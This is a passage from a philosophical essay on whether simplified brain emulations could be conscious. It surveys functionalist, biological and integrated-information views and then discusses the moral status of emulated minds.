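One way to repair the argument is to restore what the simplification left out. While some living tissue remained, the chips would have to detect real adenosine, and the devices replacing astrocytes would have to help produce it. Once surgeons had replaced the whole brain, a stored number for the adenosine level in each region might be enough. The argument would then apply to the emulation, but only because the emulation included the state variables that the modeller had hoped to omit.

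Another way to repair the argument is to split the change into two stages. In the first, we block the signal in a living person and ask whether they are still conscious. In the second, we replace the neurons of this altered brain with chips that also don't respond to the signal. Chalmers's argument applies to the second stage because the chips match the neurons they replace. Caffeine at least partly blocks adenosine receptors, and coffee drinkers are plainly conscious, which supports the view that consciousness can survive without much of this signal. The emulation might still be less patient or less easily discouraged than the original person.

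The same method could test a modulator held at a steady level. Patients who receive a constant dose of apomorphine are conscious, which suggests that consciousness is compatible with fairly steady stimulation of dopamine receptors. The method doesn't work for the arousal system, because a person who lost all arousal signals would probably be in a coma, and we would have no reason to expect an exact copy of a comatose brain to be conscious. Testing one signal at a time could also miss the effect of removing several together.

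Chalmers has suggested a third way to relax the requirement. Like Sandberg and Bostrom, he would let a copy differ from the brain by no more than the brain's own noise. Godfrey-Smith objects that neurons change as they work, so small differences build up over time. Whether or not he is right, the chips in the adenosine example wouldn't meet this relaxed requirement, because they all err in the same direction.

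### Molecules and the full job of a cell

Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, distinguishes two views among people who think biology matters to consciousness. The first is that living material lets a brain do things that an ordinary computer can't match. The second is that a computer might match all the behaviour but still lack some low-level process that consciousness requires.

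The philosopher Paul Thagard's argument in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002) fits neither view exactly. Almost all computational models of the mind leave out neurotransmitters, hormones and other molecules. Thagard argues that this would be reasonable only if the brain's relevant computations were purely electrical, and that chemistry is also involved. The evidence on neuromodulators supports this. But if molecules matter because they help the brain compute, a modeller can add their concentrations and effects to the software.

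Rosa Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the full function of a cell may be too specific for another material to perform. A neuron's activity changes its state, which alters its later responses, so a replacement would have to copy those changes as well as its spikes. According to the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Cao's point is that because nitric oxide, a signalling molecule, passes through cell membranes, a silicon brain would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places.

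This is compatible with Chalmers's principle, as Cao notes. The same organisation might guarantee the same experience even if only brain tissue could have that organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, likewise points out that the principle allows for a world where only systems made of neurons, glia and the like can be conscious.

Cao's argument is stronger against implants than against software. A program needs no physical detectors because it can calculate how nitric oxide spreads, although calculating this in enough detail might take too much computing power. Schwitzgebel thinks it is speculative to claim that biology does anything ordinary computers could never approximate, because computers are so fast.

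The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao cites, gives another reason for doubt. Living things keep their functions steady despite constant disturbance, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes, so the pattern that matters may be coarser than the activity of single cells. That fits Hanson's argument that signals in an evolved brain should not depend on most of its physical details. Cao accepts that another material may reproduce narrow abilities, and mainly doubts that it could reproduce a whole mind.

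### Rhythms, metabolism and simulated rain

*Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (Godfrey-Smith, 2026) emphasizes electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. These rhythms affect when neurons spike, and spikes affect them, but they are not just the sum of the spikes. They change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention, in flies as well as in people.

Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects flickering at different rates. Flies usually pay more attention to the larger object. When the researchers linked the smaller object to a reward, by using light to activate a reward circuit, the flies attended to it more, and a rhythm in their brains synchronised with its flicker. This links the rhythm to attention but doesn't show that the rhythm causes it. There is evidence from humans that rhythms have effects, because people did better on memory tasks when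 a device on the scalp made one slow rhythm more synchronised.

A model can include such an effect. For example, each neuron's threshold could rise and fall with the rhythm:

θ(t) = θ<sub>0</sub> − A sin(2πft)

If the frequency f is 25 cycles a second and A is 1 millivolt, the threshold falls and rises once every 40 milliseconds, over a range of 2 millivolts. An input that arrives when the threshold is low is more likely to make the neuron fire.

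Godfrey-Smith wouldn't consider a simulated rhythm enough, because the computer would calculate the rhythm without its own circuits having one. He thinks a conscious machine would need hardware with real rhythms and something like cell membranes, though it might not have to be alive. A person's experience at any moment combines sights, sounds, mood and energy level. He suggests that rhythms might explain experience because a large-scale pattern that many influences alter at once could combine them in a similar way.

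*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, takes the opposite view, that software can in principle do anything hardware can. If the modelled rhythm has all the right effects on the modelled neurons, Godfrey-Smith needs to explain what a physical rhythm would add. Block raised a different problem to Godfrey-Smith, that electric lights constantly expose people to flicker, which might be expected to disturb brain rhythms but has no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question.

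Godfrey-Smith gave metabolism a larger role in his earlier work. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, he tried to explain how experience could arise from the activity that keeps an organism alive. Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that the explanation fails, largely because metabolism divides into separate modules.

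Seth also connects consciousness with staying alive. He thinks the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its mistakes. Predictions about signals from inside the body mainly help to control the body, for instance by keeping blood pressure in a safe range, and emotions may be how this control feels. Each cell has to keep itself alive too. Some spikes, for example, may protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Living cells also keep rebuilding the material they are made of, which a computer doesn't do. Seth therefore suspects that only living things can be conscious, though they needn't be based on carbon.

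A program can model this upkeep, but Seth points out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that models a rainstorm. A model of a brain is certain to be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation, which is the point in question. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that consciousness is like rain. Consciousness could instead be like multiplication, which a computer really does when it carries out the steps.

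Being alive is also not enough for consciousness. Liver cells regulate and repair themselves without any sign of experience, and a hemisphere cut off by hemispherotomy remains alive but shows activity like that of deep sleep. Seth agrees that some living things aren't conscious and leaves open what makes the difference. If the difference is how the brain combines its signals, a functionalist could ask why living cells are needed to combine them.

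### Mechanisms below the level of computation

Block's 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* distinguishes a role, the job something does in a computation, from its realizer, the mechanism that does the job. An abacus and an electronic calculator can both add, but by different mechanisms. In a January 2026 interview on the podcast Mindscape, Block said that the mechanism might matter to consciousness even though the material doesn't. On this view, the difference between a wooden abacus and an iron one wouldn't matter, but the difference between an abacus and a calculator might.

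Block asks whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. A computer can carry out the computations that describe water turning to ice without anything freezing, but a computer that carries out the steps of reasoning arguably does reason. Block thinks nobody knows which of these consciousness resembles, and says he has no strong evidence that consciousness requires biology.

One candidate for the crucial mechanism is the brain's constant switching between electrical and chemical signals. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), another SelfAwarePatterns post, Block considers whether chemical signals matter because they let neurons inhibit one another, but admits that some electrical synapses can do this too. Godfrey-Smith adds that chemical synapses may be a good way to build a brain that can learn, which wouldn't explain why they would produce experience.

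The blog post asks anyone who thinks biology is crucial to name the mechanism and say why technology couldn't have it. The demand is reasonable, but nobody has met it convincingly. It also applies to functionalists, who can't explain why the right computation should feel like anything. Experiments may not settle the question, because they usually identify what matters to consciousness by how it affects what people say and do. A sufficiently detailed emulation would reproduce those effects whether or not it was conscious.

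Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru try to keep the idea that consciousness is computation while tying it to living matter. Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* lists two features they consider essential: brains compute at many inseparable scales, partly to save energy, and they combine discrete events such as spikes with quantities that vary continuously. In their talk *On biological and artificial consciousness*, they call the usual contrast between silicon and neurons misleading because the two differ so much in scale and organisation.

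If the scales are inseparable, Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of scale separation is wrong, and a network of simple neurons would leave out part of the computation. A model with several linked scales might include that part. The continuous quantities are a weaker obstacle to matching what a brain does. A 32-bit number can divide a range of 100 millivolts into about 4 billion steps, each far smaller than the random fluctuations in a neuron's voltage. To exclude every digital model, Milinkovic and Aru need to explain why a quantity must be continuous even when noise hides the difference between continuous values and such small steps.

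### Integrated information and the physical computer

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives a different reason to doubt that a digital emulation would be conscious. According to IIT, a conscious experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects in a physical system. Roughly, the system's parts must affect one another in a way that can't be reduced to the effects of separate pieces. Seth explains that, under IIT, a network with the right physical feedback has some consciousness whatever its material, living or not, while a network whose signals travel only forwards has none.

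Two neurons that each copy the other's last state could be replaced by two electronic units with a wire in each direction. Each unit would then directly change the other. An ordinary computer would instead store the neurons' states as numbers in memory. A processor would read one number, write the other, and then use the same circuits for the next pair of neurons. The program preserves the rule linking the neurons, but the physical causes and effects are those of the processor and memory.

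In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues applied IIT to a small system of on-off units and a simple computer that simulated it exactly. The two did the same thing, but according to the theory they did not have the same experience. Findlay's team concluded that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, perhaps even by modelling every neuron, without reproducing the person's experience. Under IIT, adding glia or molecules to the program wouldn't change this. A machine with the right physical connections might be conscious, even if its units were fairly simple.

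Chalmers's argument challenges this. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny person who follows its rules. These people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records, until one of them does all the work, much as a single processor does. The system's behaviour never changes, so if experience disappears along the way, there must again be someone like Joe. A defender of IIT can accept this, but only by agreeing that what people believe about their experience can differ from the experience itself.

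In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a related problem. For a network with feedback, one can build a larger network without feedback that gives the same outputs over a limited time. According to IIT, only the network with feedback is conscious, but no test based on their outputs could tell them apart. Defenders of IIT reply that the theory starts from the structure of experience, so reports are not its only support.

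### What more detail could fix

If an emulation isn't conscious, adding detail to the software would solve the problem on some of these views but not on others.

| View | Would enough detail in the software do? | What else might work |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes, if it fixed all behaviour | One chip for each neuron |
| Thagard | Nothing in the argument rules it out | – |
| Cao | Possibly, but the detail may be out of reach | Material that works very much like brain tissue |
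| Block | Perhaps not | Other materials with the same mechanisms |
| Godfrey-Smith | No | Hardware with its own large-scale rhythms |
| Milinkovic and Aru | Not on a conventional computer | Hardware that computes as living tissue does |
| Seth | Probably not | Artificial life |
| IIT | No | Hardware with the right physical feedback |

A modeller who accepts one of the first three views has good reason to include neuromodulators and astrocytes whenever they affect behaviour. On the last five views, even a program that simulated every molecule might feel nothing. Leaving out glia would then make little difference to whether the program was conscious, though it could still make the program worse at thinking or remembering.

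### The moral status of a simplified emulation

Many people hold that a being deserves moral consideration if and only if it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences. Seth warns that conscious machines could suffer in large numbers, perhaps in ways people would not recognise. He discusses AI in general, and neither he nor Godfrey-Smith says how much biology an emulation could lack before it stopped mattering morally.

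Godfrey-Smith expects consciousness to come in degrees, with no sharp line between animals that have it and animals that don't. This makes it harder to say which animals count morally, and he leaves that question open. If simplified emulations could be conscious at all, they might also be borderline cases. A model without dopamine or astrocytes, for example, might have fewer or stranger feelings.

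How much concern a simulated fly deserves depends heavily on which theory of consciousness one accepts. Godfrey-Smith sees more reason for caution about many simple animals than about present-day computers, whatever program they run. On his view, a real fly deserves more concern than even a very detailed emulation running on such a computer. A functionalist should give the two equal weight if the emulation is accurate enough.

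An emulation's behaviour could mislead people about whether it feels anything. A copied person would probably insist on being conscious even if it wasn't, because it would have the original's habits of speech. But an emulation without dopamine might suffer while hardly moving or complaining, much as Leonard L. could think but barely speak. Seth thinks it would be a mistake to devote care to machines that feel nothing, but he also worries that people who ignore convincing signs of feeling could become callous.

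In 2014 Anders Sandberg proposed that, as a precaution, we should assume an emulation could have any mental property the original had and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse, including pain relief, which researchers might provide by blocking the relevant signals in the software. This rule would be easy to follow for one mouse, but much harder for a laboratory that wanted to run a million copies to find out which parts of the brain it could leave out.
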